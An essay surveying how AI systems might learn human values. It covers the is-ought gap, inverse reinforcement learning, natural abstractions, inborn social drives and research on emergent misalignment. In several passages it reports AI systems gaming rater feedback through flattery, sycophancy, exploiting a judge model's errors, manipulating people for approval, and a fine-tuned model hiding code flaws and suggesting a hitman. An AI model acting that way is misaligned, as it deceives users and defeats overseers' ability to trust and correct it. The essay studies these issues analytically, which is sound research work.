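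Setting the threshold at 0.8 involves a value judgement. Flagging a patient whose risk is p makes sense when p times the harm of missing a real case is greater than (1 − p) times the harm of a false alarm. At p = 0.8, the two are equal only if a false alarm is four times as harmful as a missed case. Hardly any doctor would agree to that if asked directly, and no number of patient records could show whether it was right.

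The example is convincing, but the theorems add less than Rivelli suggests. They apply just as much to learning grammar or recognising faces, which networks do very well with quite general assumptions. So they don't show that every built-in assumption is an ethical one.

Rivelli's last problem is that applying an abstract norm requires hearing from the people it affects and seeing how it works in practice. He admits that this obstacle is weaker and that machines that learn from experience might partly overcome it. His overall conclusion is fairly mild. It rules out a machine that gets its ethics from data with no human choices, which few developers are trying to build.

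### Supplying one premise

The simplest reply to the objection is to give the system the premise it lacks. A designer could build in "do what people would judge right after careful reflection" and let the system learn from data what people would judge right. The argument from data to action is then valid.

Kim and colleagues consider a cruder premise, that machines ought to have our values. They accept that it fills the logical gap, but ask what justifies it. In the 2018 version of their argument, they add that the premise is self-defeating, because people don't want machines, or even themselves, to have all the values they see in others. Deferring to considered judgement largely avoids this second problem because, on reflection, people reject some of their own behaviour.

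It would also do better in the slaveholding state. Many defenders of slavery held false beliefs about the people they enslaved, and professed a religion that required them to treat others as they would wish to be treated. With better information and more consistency, some would have changed their minds. Perhaps not all of them would, and then the designer has to make another moral decision, about whose reflection counts and whether to consult the enslaved.

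Dale and Saad describe an approach that assumes even less. Designers can set an indirect target, such as whatever the true moral theory recommends, without knowing what that is. This avoids the charge of copying human mistakes, but it is hard to train a system towards something nobody can measure. Human preferences are much easier to measure, but Dale and Saad point out that this doesn't make them the right target.

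Anyone who replies in this way concedes that the data alone don't determine what a system should do. The concession is small, because "You promised, so you ought to go" also depends on an unstated premise about promises, and people still manage to act on such reasoning.

### Children are in the same position

When children hear their parents say that hitting is wrong, they are learning from a fact about what their parents say. If learning from such facts leaves a machine with no justification for its moral beliefs, it seems to leave children with none either. Yet most of us think a six-year-old can know that it is wrong to torment a cat.

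She probably knows it partly because she believes what she is told. When her mother says "that's cruel", she takes her mother's word for something about the cat, rather than treating the remark as data about her mother. A system could likewise use text to predict what people will say about cruelty, or as testimony about cruelty itself. Rivelli is right that pretraining rewards only prediction, but developers can then train a model to rely on some of what it has read, just as a child relies on some people more than others.

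Spizzirri sees an important difference between a child's moral development, which is a continuing exchange with other people, and a single extraction of values from data. The child can ask why, see the cat run away and change her mind, which is a good reason to want AI systems that can do the same. But the replies she gets and the things she sees are still facts, so they give her no way to get from facts to what ought to be done that a machine couldn't also have.

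Inborn moral knowledge would not establish what ought to be done either. If people are born with a rule against intentional battery, that is a fact about them, and we can still ask whether the rule is right. The is-ought gap is therefore as much a problem for nativists as for empiricists.

However, the comparison with children also applies to a child in a slaveholding family, who believes her mother when she says that slavery is acceptable. If the machine is in the same position as this child, both can have good grounds for trusting their teachers and still learn something monstrous.

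### Reward as evidence

In *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*, Wentworth and Lorell start by observing that people find out about their own values. Someone might say, "I thought I wanted that job, but it was only what everyone expected of me." If people can be wrong about what they value, they must get evidence about it from somewhere. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that this evidence is reward, meaning the brain's signals of pleasure and displeasure.

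In one example, a diner tries escamoles for the first time and enjoys them, so she concludes that she values them. Then she learns that they are ant larvae, feels disgusted and lowers her estimate of how much she values them. When someone tells her they are healthy, she raises her estimate because she already values health, even though she has felt no new pleasure. She then reflects that people have an automatic aversion to putting insects in their mouths. This gives her another explanation for her disgust, so she partly disregards it.

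Invented numbers can illustrate this last step. Suppose she starts with a 20% suspicion that eating escamoles goes against her values. If she has a 90% chance of feeling disgusted when something goes against her values and a 10% chance when it doesn't, feeling disgusted should raise her suspicion to about 69%. But if she has an automatic aversion to insects, she would probably feel disgusted either way, say with chances of 95% and 90%. Her suspicion should then rise only to about 21%.

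This is an attractive account of how people learn what they care about. But "values" here means something inside a person's mind, so the account explains how to infer what someone values from what is. A planter who enjoyed being obeyed would learn from his pleasure that he valued obedience, but we could still ask whether he ought to have been obeyed. The account also assumes that reward is evidence of values, which is the kind of linking premise that the objection requires.

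Facts about human judgement may be enough to work out what a system ought to do if its goal is to serve people's values. That goal would give it a reason not to take every recorded reaction at face value, since the same choice can come from conviction, habit or a misunderstanding. But the rewards a language model receives in training are evidence of what its raters approved of, and little evidence of any values of its own.

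### If evolution gave us our values

The diner disregards her disgust because she has found a cause for it unrelated to her values. Evolutionary debunking arguments apply similar reasoning to moral beliefs. Dale and Saad adapt an example from the philosopher Richard Joyce. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that someone slipped you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief might still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. Debunkers argue that natural selection worked like the pill, giving people moral beliefs that helped them survive and reproduce, whether or not those beliefs were true.

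Some of these arguments are local, meaning they target only some of our values. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer think evolution undermines selfish values but not universal benevolence. François Jaquet argues against the belief that humans matter more than other animals. Global arguments, such as Sharon Street's, target all our values, on the grounds that knowing moral truths would not have helped our ancestors reproduce. All of these arguments are very controversial.

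Nativists should find these arguments more troubling than empiricists do. If loyalty to one's own group is innate because loyal groups survived, a system that learns from people will pick up that loyalty, and it isn't obvious that the system should. Dale and Saad show that the answer depends on what the system is designed to follow. If it follows people's actual preferences, it will copy the bias unless people also want the bias corrected, but if it follows what people would want with full information, it should copy only what they would keep after learning where it came from.

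Many values would probably pass that test. Parents' love for their children presumably evolved because it kept children alive, and few parents would give it up on learning this. An AI system might discard such values too readily. Dale and Saad worry that one trained to reject biases against outsiders could go on to reject the special importance of friends and family. An argument that debunked all values would be worse, because it would undermine even the instruction to follow the true moral theory. A system might also notice that humans had deliberately shaped its values and reject them for that reason.

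They conclude that it is safer for a system to change its values too little in response to such arguments than too much, and that people should be able to correct it. They suggest giving power to a "parliament" of AI systems with different moral outlooks, which can act only when its members largely agree. As a test, they imagine giving three versions of GPT-4 fabricated evidence that evolution explains away our belief that early death is bad. The three then vote on whether to kill someone in return for a slightly bigger budget. The parliament passes the test if at least one votes against the killing.

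Caution of this kind makes sense when the starting values are decent. In the slaveholding state it would have protected slavery, because the system would have been slow to stop approving of it. Three versions of the same model, trained on the same newspapers, might also have agreed with each other too easily.

Nichols's theory of moral learning offers a partial answer to the debunkers. Joshua Greene, for example, targets values that make some acts wrong even when they would have the best consequences. If Nichols is right, people learn many such rules by sound statistical inference, including rules that forbid causing harm but not allowing it. Their belief in those rules would then come from reasoning well about their evidence, which makes it not much like a belief that came from a pill.

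Good reasoning from bad judgements can lead to a bad rule. A planter's daughter who heard people condemn three neighbours for sheltering runaway slaves would rationally conclude that there was a rule against it. A system that learned this way could improve if people gave it better judgements to learn from. Somebody would still have to decide which judgements were better, for example that the testimony of people who had escaped slavery should count for more than sermons defending it.

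## Inferring what people value from fallible behaviour

The is-ought gap matters less if an AI assistant only has to work out what its user values, whether or not she is right to value it, and help her get it. What she values is a question of fact, but a hard one, because people often fail to do what they want to do.

### Working backwards from choices

Reinforcement learning trains a system to earn as much reward as possible. This works well when the reward is obvious, as in chess, where it can be 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. There is no equally obvious reward for scrambling an egg, let alone running a household. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, infers the reward from people's behaviour. It assumes that people are pursuing some reward and looks for the reward function, a score for each action in each situation, that best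 explains what they did. A system can then pursue that reward in situations nobody has demonstrated.

Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning. Researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24%.

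The method needs an assumption about how well people pursue their rewards. Researchers usually assume that people are "noisily rational", meaning that they tend to choose the better option but make random mistakes. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, give the most common formula for the probability of a choice c:

P(c) ∝ exp(β × U(c))

Here U(c) is the expected utility of choice c, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. They choose at random if β is 0 and almost always choose the best option if β is very large.

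Suppose Marta smokes a cigarette after dinner on 95 evenings out of 100. If β is 1, the formula implies that smoking has about 2.9 more units of utility for her than not smoking. Any other positive β would change the size of this gap but not its direction. Yet Marta has said for years that she wants to stop. The formula treats the five evenings when she didn't smoke as mistakes, because random error can explain an occasional lapse but not one that happens almost every evening.

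### The same behaviour with opposite values

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether an observer could infer a person's values without assuming how rational she is. They divide the person into a reward function R, which says how good each action is for her, and a "planner" p, which turns rewards into behaviour and includes all her biases and bad habits. Together these produce her policy π, which is what she would do in every possible situation:

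p(R) = π

They suppose the observer already knows π and can therefore predict everything Marta will do. The observer still can't tell which planner and reward produced π. She could be perfectly rational, with a reward of 1 for whatever she in fact does and 0 for anything else. She could be perfectly anti-rational, always choosing what she values least, with the opposite reward. Or she could be indifferent to everything and act purely from habit. The noisily rational formula has the same problem, because reversing the signs of β and of every utility leaves β × U(c), and therefore every prediction, unchanged.

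Marta's own words don't settle the matter, because saying that she wants to stop is also something she does.

| Reading of Marta | Why she smokes | Why she says she wants to stop | What an assistant serving her values would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | She wants to | It keeps the peace at home | Keep her supplied with cigarettes |
| Anti-rational | She hates it | She hates saying it | Stop her smoking, but also push her into everything else she avoids, such as oncoming traffic |
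| Indifferent | Habit | Habit | Nothing in particular |
| Ordinary | Her cravings usually win | She means it | Help her stop |

When several explanations fit the evidence equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Any explanation that fits must generate all of Marta's behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. The three strange explanations need only that program and a few extra lines, so they are about as simple as any explanation that fits her behaviour can be.

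The ordinary explanation probably needs a longer program, because it has to specify how strong each of Marta's biases is. In one experiment, digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of those people's values would have to separate what they wanted from the effect of the digits. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this part of the argument only as a conjecture. But even if the ordinary explanation were the simplest, reversing both its planner and its reward would add very little to the program and would give Marta exactly the opposite values.

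It matters a great deal to Marta which version the assistant has, because the assistant uses the reward without the planner. The same trick might work against any theory. For example, a physicist could reverse the laws of nature and the starting conditions so that the changes cancelled out. Nobody thinks this is a problem for physics, since a physicist who only wants predictions can use either version.

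A roughly correct account of human irrationality may not be enough either. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites a proof that a wrong account almost always leads to a wrong reward, and another that, in some settings, tiny errors in the account can cause enormous errors in the reward. The Google Maps project suggests that the method can still be useful where people are fairly competent, as most are at finding their way home.

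Observing a person's reasoning as well as their behaviour might help us infer what they value. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob, with a hand that loses only if he holds two particular cards. She stays in. She may want his money and have worked out that he is unlikely to have the cards, or she may want to flatter him by losing and think his confidence shows that he has them. She does the same thing in both cases, but her reasoning would show which she wants. To read that reasoning, we would need to know what her brain states represent, which is hard to establish even for the internal states of a small language model.

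### How people read one another

Marta's friends easily infer that she wants to stop and finds it hard. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that they don't learn these assumptions from observation.

A nativist would naturally explain the assumptions as inborn. This makes a stronger claim than the usual poverty of the stimulus argument, because even a complete record of behaviour would not be enough to show what people prefer. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* also distinguishes inferring what people prefer from predicting what they will do. A child could be very good at predicting when her mother will smoke without knowing whether her mother wants to smoke.

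However, an empiricist about morality could accept that we are born assuming that people usually try to get what they want. That assumption would be knowledge about minds, like inborn concepts of agent and intention, which the empiricist could also accept.

An empiricist can also point out that children learn from their own experience as well as from watching other people. A girl who has promised to leave the biscuits alone and then eaten one knows what it is like to act against a resolution. She can understand Marta by assuming that other people are like her. Other people's behaviour alone can't prove this assumption, but the assumption is much more general than a list of inborn facts about human motives.

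Some of the assumptions probably come from culture. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study by Joan Miller in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another study, people disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds when the researchers argued for one of the answers.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming that people make sensible use of limited time, memory and attention, which they call resource rationality. Habits save people the effort of planning, so a cigarette that Marta lights without thinking is weak evidence of what she values. A week spent comparing courses for people who want to quit would be better evidence. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this approach may avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, but it does so by adding an assumption about how people think. Armstrong and Mindermann expected related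 ideas to be extremely difficult to apply in practice.

### Inferring whom people care about

Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, show how much built-in structure can help a learner. Their model concerns how people weigh their own welfare against other people's. In slightly simplified notation, the utility of an outcome for person i is

U_i = (1 − γ_i) R_i + γ_i Σ_j α_ij R_j

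R_i is i's own welfare, and R_j is the welfare of another person j. γ_i says how much i cares about others compared with herself, and α_ij says how much weight she gives to j in particular. That weight comes from a second formula:

α_ij = φ_ij + Σ_p w_i^p f^p(i, j)

Each p is a kind of relationship, such as being relatives, belonging to the same group, having a reciprocal relationship or both being people. The function f^p(i, j) is 1 if i and j have that relationship and 0 otherwise, and the weight w_i^p is how much i thinks the relationship matters. The term φ_ij covers any special feeling that i has for j.

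Suppose Rosa can give up 4 units of welfare so that someone else gains 10. Her γ is 0.5, and she gives a weight of 0.25 to kinship, 0.15 to shared group membership and 0.1 to everyone. Her cousin, who belongs to her group, gets a total weight of 0.5, so helping him changes her utility by 0.5 × (−4) + 0.5 × 0.5 × 10 = 0.5, and she helps. A stranger from another group gets a weight of only 0.1. Helping him would change her utility by −1.5, so she probably doesn't.

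Without these principles, a learner would have to work out separately how much each person cares about every other person, which means 380 numbers for a society of 20. With them, it needs only a few weights for each person, and it can expect members of the same group to have similar weights. After observing Rosa favour her cousin, the learner can predict how she will treat an aunt it has never observed.

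Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues simulated a society of 20 people in two groups. The learner saw 500, 1,000 or 2,000 decisions, mostly by its own relatives and group. It quickly inferred how these people weighted relationships but remained uncertain about the other group.

This was an easier problem than Armstrong and Mindermann's, because the simulated people chose according to the same noisily rational formula that the learner assumed. The learner also started with information about which kinds of relationship might matter. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues leave open whether children are born sensitive to these relationships or learn about them. Their model shows that such structure makes fast learning possible, as Nichols's work does for general statistical inference. A learner that applied the same formula to Marta's evenings would still conclude that she prefers to smoke.

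### What people write about their failings

Language models have evidence that this learner lacked. People write about the cigarettes they regret, the excuses they made and their reasons for trying again to quit. Writing is behaviour too, so in principle an anti-rational person could have written all of it. But a language model can learn how people who already share the assumptions use words like "want", "tempted" and "gave in", much as it learns how they use "cruel", so it doesn't have to discover people's values from scratch. Hardly anyone describes a smoker as perfectly anti-rational, so a model trained on what people write should give that explanation almost no probability.

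*Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) describes a way to use this knowledge. A language model proposes hypotheses about someone's preferences and estimates how likely each action would be if each hypothesis were true. These estimates contain the assumptions that behaviour alone couldn't supply. After the person acts, the system uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each hypothesis. Suppose it starts with even odds between two hypotheses: that Marta enjoys smoking and only says she wants to stop to please her family, or that she really wants to stop. It then learns that she has secretly paid for a course to help her quit. If the language model gives this a 2% chance under the first hypothesis and a 20% chance under the second, the odds become 10 to 1 that she wants to stop.

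There is some evidence that models learn these assumptions from text. In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) asked models to infer people's preferences from 47 choices between sets of objects. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its inferences correlated at 0.97 with those people made from the same choices.

GPT-4o was much worse at predicting what people would do. Given nearly 10,000 choices between gambles, it predicted that people would almost always take the one with the higher average payoff. The correlation between its predictions and that strategy was 0.94, compared with 0.48 for people's real choices. Psychologists have found that people also think others are more rational than they are, so the model seems to have learned how people explain behaviour better than how they behave. Liu and colleagues suggest that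 this may be partly because editing removes mistakes from books and articles before models are trained on them.

A model with this bias might conclude too readily that Marta smokes because she wants to. But these models are now old, and people write far more about struggling with addiction than about choosing between gambles. A model can probably learn from text most of the assumptions that Marta's friends use, along with their mistakes and disagreements. Some writers treat addiction as an illness and others as a weakness of character, and a model trained on both still needs a way to choose between them. It will also have less evidence about someone who never explains herself.

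### Preferences and the reasons behind them

Even if a system correctly infers that Marta would prefer not to smoke, it still has to find out why. If she is worried about her lungs, she might be happy to switch to nicotine gum. If she hates being dependent on nicotine, gum would leave her with the same problem. If she is mainly worried about money, a cheaper brand might do.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to treating preferences as basic. A preference only ranks one option above another, and people construct these rankings from their values and reasons. A system that knows the rankings but not the reasons will often guess wrongly about new options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling a decision in three steps: the person judges the options by each of her values separately, weighs those values against each other where she can, and then chooses.

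Sometimes a person can't weigh her values against each other. She may have to choose between staying in a democracy, where she faces a serious risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may neither prefer one option nor consider them equally good, but a utility function has to give each a score, which implies a ranking she doesn't have.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think language models may have learned roughly what words like "helpful" and "honest" mean. They would use a language model's knowledge within the three-step process rather than rely on the language model alone to model a person.

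Information about people's reasons can also be lost as it passes through organisations. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) gives the example of a person who wants meaningful connection. Her feed's recommendation system measures engagement, the company turns this into a count of daily users, and investors see quarterly revenue.

Reducing values to a single score gives a compact representation and lets a system compare options that nobody has ranked. This may be all a system needs to choose a route home. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept the approach for narrow tasks where people are willing to trade their values off against each other.

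Much alignment research uses preferences without explaining how they relate to values. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* reviewed 94 papers from 2016 to 2024 and found that 79% neither defined nor described values. Preferences stood in for values in 82% of the papers, and 91% didn't specify whose values they addressed.

These figures probably overstate how much the whole field relies on preferences, because the reviewers searched for work that cited four influential papers, including some of the best-known on learning from human preferences. The reviewers also agreed only 75% of the time on whether a paper defined values, and some of that agreement would have happened by chance.

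A paper can also be useful without a theory of value if it is clear about what it has measured. One of the four influential papers describes its method as fitting GPT-3 to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly the researchers and the people they hired to label its answers. Calling the result "human values" would claim much more. If one of those labellers prefers a reply that helps a smoker quit, a simple comparison records which reply she chose but not her reasons.

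## From knowing human values to acting on them

Suppose an assistant has worked out that Marta wants to stop smoking because she hates being dependent on nicotine. A doctor could use that knowledge to help her, and a cigarette company could use it to keep her as a customer. How the assistant uses it depends on its goals. The optimistic argument rests on the assumption that training can turn what a system has learned about values into its goals.

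### Why a predictor might form a concept of human values

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth asks in his 2020 essay *Alignment By Default* whether this could happen without anyone inventing a special technique. He first imagines a model that simulates every molecule in some people's bodies and so could predict anything they did. In a sense the model would contain their values, but nobody could easily pick those values out and give them to another system as a goal. Wentworth thinks doing that is harder than learning a model that contains the values.

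Trees raise the same problem. A simulation of every molecule in a forest contains trees, but nothing in it stands for "tree". Yet neural networks trained only to predict often have something simple that stands for trees, such as a single neuron or a direction in the activity of a few neurons. Wentworth's explanation is that "tree" is a natural abstraction, a summary of whatever information is relevant far away. The exact positions of a tree's molecules make no detectable difference on the other side of a field, because noise in the air between hides their effects, but the tree's height might still matter there. Much the same summary works for predicting any distant thing, so a learner that has to discard most details because of limited capacity has good reason to keep it. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, many different learners, human or artificial, will therefore arrive at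 the same concepts.

Evolution assembled human values haphazardly, but Wentworth argues that they could still be learned as a natural abstraction, since trees are also messy inside. On this view, "human" is a natural abstraction, and people have values in roughly the way that trees have branching patterns. Wentworth gave a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained to predict would end up with a simple representation of human values.

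*Natural Latents* (2025), by Wentworth and David Lorell, develops a mathematical version of the idea. If someone flips a bent coin thousands of times in the morning and thousands more in the afternoon, anyone who knows the coin's bias learns nothing more about the afternoon's flips from the morning's. Someone who doesn't know the bias could estimate it very accurately from either set alone. A variable that meets both conditions, at least approximately, is a natural latent. If two learners have different concepts but both track natural latents, they should in principle be able to translate those concepts into each other's terms.

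Values do less well by this standard. Someone who inferred human values from New Zealanders' answers about wife-beating would get a different result from someone who used answers from Tajikistan. Wentworth has since called differences between cultures the main kind of argument for doubting that human values are a natural abstraction. Wentworth also says that the 2020 essay badly explained its claim, which was meant to be that the things people care about are natural abstractions. Wentworth later considered that claim at least 85% likely, but leaves open whether the values themselves are natural abstractions. So any good predictor might have the concepts of a child, a forest and a promise, while the importance people attach to each might be specific to humans.

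One commenter replied that almost any intelligent species would probably have the concept of a sphere, but none would think of the exact shape of a human body without meeting us. Any species that dealt with us would soon need a concept of that shape, and human values may be similar. If so, language models could learn about them from their training data, which is almost entirely human writing. The directions that researchers have found for moral concerns suggest that models do learn something of the kind. But a model could have a concept of human values without holding them, just as a species could have a concept of the human body without wanting to have one.

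### Aiming at values or at the ratings

Developers who want a system to act on human values have to give it feedback, which is only a proxy for those values. Wentworth imagines a system that has already formed a simple concept of human values by learning to predict. When developers then train it on data about what people want, using that concept may be the easiest way for it to score well.

Whether this works depends on the mistakes in the data. In an invented example, raters compare 1,000 pairs of replies and choose the worse one 50 times. If those mistakes are random, no rule can predict them, so a system that always gives the better reply will match the raters 950 times, and no other system will do better on average. But if the raters made 40 of the mistakes because the worse reply flattered them, a system that has learned to predict when flattery will sway them can match them 990 times.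 Training will then favour that system over the one that always gives the better reply.

The data therefore has to be good enough to indicate human values, but not so good that it reveals how the raters make their mistakes. Wentworth admits that such data may not exist. If the system has a simple concept of human values, Wentworth gives this path a 10 to 20% chance of producing an aligned system. Multiplying by the earlier 70% gives 7 to 14%, and Wentworth's overall estimate is about 10%, or perhaps half that in the long run. Wentworth most expects this path to fail because people will try many systems and keep the ones that seem to do what they want, which also selects for systems that are good at appearing to do what people want.

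These are one person's guesses from before chatbots were in wide use. Language models have since made the 70% estimate look reasonable, or even low, but they have provided less support for the other estimate. Models often agree with users' mistaken beliefs, as we would expect if training had taught them partly to please.

### Learning values faster with human-like concepts

*Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2024) tests whether an AI system learns human values faster, and does less harm while learning, if its concepts resemble people's. The paper gives the example of a robot assistant that steals some candy. When its owner objects, the robot should also avoid other acts the owner would consider similar, which it can do only if it groups acts roughly as the owner does.

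The researchers asked people to rate the morality of 50 acts from 0 to 100 and to judge how similar the acts were. They then gave a simple learning program a table of similarities from one of several language models. For 1,000 rounds, the program chose from 25 of the acts and received a reward roughly equal to the chosen act's morality rating. It then chose among the other 25 acts without any more learning.

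Programs with more human-like tables did much better on the new acts. How human-like the table was had a correlation of .63 with the average rating of the acts chosen and −.69 with the number of immoral choices. The results for safety during learning were weaker. The correlation with the average rating was .36, and programs with more human-like tables made slightly more immoral choices (a correlation of .14). When the researchers repeated the experiment with nine other ratings, the second correlation was also in the wrong direction for compassion, integrity and loyalty. Wynn and colleagues say that human-like representations support safe exploration, but their figures for morality don't clearly show this.

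In a more extreme comparison, a program that used people's own similarity judgments made about 38 immoral choices in the 1,000 rounds, while one that judged acts similar if their descriptions were about the same length made 594. So a learner with very strange concepts would be dangerous, even if small differences between language models matter less.

Human-like concepts also helped programs learn which acts people associated with social status and popularity, so they would also help a system designed to seek popularity. In every version, the program pursued whatever the researchers rewarded. The researchers studied how quickly a system can learn values and assumed that it would act on them.

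### The dispute over Barnett's post

Matthew Barnett's 2023 post on value misspecification started a long argument about how much progress language models represent. He aimed it at Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In an old essay, Yudkowsky had imagined asking a wish-granting machine to get your mother out of a burning building. The machine might throw her out, because the wish omitted most of what you care about. In a 2017 talk, Soares told the story of Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which is told to fill a cauldron and floods the room.

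Barnett takes such stories to mean that it would be hard to specify a function that judges how good any outcome is about as reliably as an ordinary person could, and also hard to make an AI system care about that function. Barnett argues that GPT-4 came close to providing the function, because people could describe an outcome to it and get a sensible judgment. Providing the function takes more than understanding human values, since a system that understood them might lie about them or say nothing. Barnett does not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values.

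Yudkowsky answered that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He saw getting a system to prefer something as a different problem from getting it to predict it, and said the complexity of wishes mattered because a complicated goal is harder to instil than a simple one. Bensinger asked how, concretely, a better grasp of language would help people control a superintelligence. One critic said that a program could also call a random phone number and ask whoever answered what was good, but nobody thinks this would solve the problem. Barnett's defenders replied that a stranger on the phone is slow and knows nothing about the situation, whereas a language model can be part of the system that makes the decision.

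Soares also doubted that GPT-4 had solved the problem of specification. He said the difficult part was always finding a goal that stays good when a powerful system pursues it as far as it can, rather than knowing what to do when a woman is in labour and the car has a flat tyre.

A system might choose bad plans even if it uses a language model that judges them accurately. Suppose the system considers a million plans, of which ten are excellent. The model gives all ten top marks, but also gives top marks to one in 10,000 of the others, including some disastrous ones. Although the model is rarely wrong, about 100 of the 110 plans with top marks don't deserve them, so a system that picks one of the 110 at random will probably pick an undeserving plan. It would do even worse if it searched for plans that exploit the model's mistakes.

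One reader of the exchange suggested that the two sides meant different things by "human values". Barnett meant roughly what people say when asked. Yudkowsky and Soares meant what people would want if they knew more and had reflected in an ideal way, which Yudkowsky calls coherent extrapolated volition. In the slaveholding state of the 1840s, these two definitions could have led to opposite conclusions about slavery. A model can learn what people say by reading what they write, but it would need to do new moral thinking of its own to find out what they would think after such reflection. Barnett agreed that this was a harder target, but pointed out that Yudkowsky himself had recommended first building AI systems for limited tasks, which need a much less complete account of what is good.

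Barnett seems right that specifying ordinary values was easier than the stories about wishes and brooms suggested. The pessimists have admitted that they didn't expect AI to become so good with language so early. But this supports the claim that models can learn moral concepts, which the pessimists don't dispute, and isn't evidence either way about whether those concepts motivate models. The pessimists' position needs evidence too. Another participant asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 merely predicts human preferences and doesn't in some sense share them.

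### Inborn drives without inborn concepts

Most people care at least somewhat about others, so something must turn their moral knowledge into concern. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, thinks inborn drives do this. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, he divides the brain into two systems. The "Learning Subsystem", which includes the cortex, starts out random and learns during a person's lifetime. The "Steering Subsystem", which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem, is built to a genetic plan and supplies rewards, for example when a hungry person eats.

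*Social drives 1* applies this picture to compassion. A person has to learn the concept of world peace, and she comes to want world peace for its own sake if thinking about it comes just before a reward. Byrnes adds that this desire fades if the thought stops predicting rewards. Two kinds of reward matter most for morality. "Sympathy Reward" makes it pleasant to see friends happy and unpleasant to see them suffer. "Approval Reward" makes it pleasant when people we like or admire think well of us.

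These rewards also have to respond to things a person believes but doesn't currently perceive. If you see a large spider and close your eyes, you don't feel safe, because you still think the spider is there. Similarly, believing that a faraway friend is in pain can distress you. Byrnes uses this to explain moral principles. He thinks that when someone considers the principle that no sentient being should suffer, the two social rewards largely determine whether it seems appealing.

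This is nativism about motives. People learn the concept "cruel", but cruelty bothers them because of drives they were born with. Whether it is also nativism about morality is less clear. Byrnes thinks the same brain circuit also produces spite towards enemies, so it isn't specific to morality, and it contains nothing like Mikhail's rules. An empiricist such as Buckner, who includes empathy among the mind's general faculties, could accept much of this view.

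If Byrnes is right, a learner without such drives could judge moral cases perfectly and not care about any of them. The drives don't guarantee good behaviour either. Because other people's suffering is unpleasant, we have a reason to look away from it, or to decide that the sufferer is an enemy or doesn't matter. Byrnes cites indifference to the suffering of slaves as an example of missing sympathy, and concern for teddy bears as an example of misplaced sympathy.

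Byrnes has considered giving future AI systems versions of both drives. A powerful system with sympathy alone might keep everyone permanently drugged and happy. A drive for approval might counteract this by making the system proud of being honest and respecting people's wishes. But the system could also gain approval by manipulating people, and Byrnes doesn't claim to know how to prevent this.

Some critics think Byrnes attributes too much of human behaviour to genes. One argues that a general learning system with a few basic drives, mainly curiosity, altruism and a wish to control its surroundings, explains most of it. This view still treats altruism as inborn, so the disagreement is mostly about how much else is inborn. A more radical reply is that human values are largely social constructions, which people store as webs of associations between words, and that a language model should be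 able to learn these associations. But even its proposer accepts that basic drives direct people's attention towards social matters, and associations between words don't explain why anyone acts on the values they represent.

Another reply is that language models are considerate most of the time, even though they have no hypothalamus. Byrnes is mainly concerned with future systems that learn more like brains do, and attributes language models' abilities to their imitation of people. A model that imitates writers whose inborn drives made them kind will tend to write kindly. Researchers can test how robust that kindness is by training the model on something else.

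### When narrow training changes conduct broadly

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for coding help and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning it. The model learned to write insecure code, as expected, but it also began to give appalling answers to questions unrelated to programming. When a user wrote that they had had enough of their husband, it suggested hiring a hitman. On eight selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned in this way, compared with none of the original GPT-4o's. The newer GPT-4.1 reached about 50%, and weaker models hardly showed the effect.

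The researchers call this emergent misalignment. The model already knew what a malicious adviser would say, and after the fine-tuning it sometimes said it. New moral beliefs learned from the examples can't explain the change, because the 6,000 pieces of code contain nothing about marriage or murder.

The control experiments suggest that the apparent intention behind the code mattered. When the researchers trained a model on the same insecure code but had the user ask for it, for example for teaching purposes, the model did not become broadly misaligned. Only the original examples showed an assistant dishonestly hiding flaws from a user who trusted it. If that difference explains the results, the model's grasp of a moral distinction affected what it learned from the examples. Fine-tuning also caused broad misalignment in a model that had only been pretrained, so the effect doesn't depend on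 how companies turn models into assistants.

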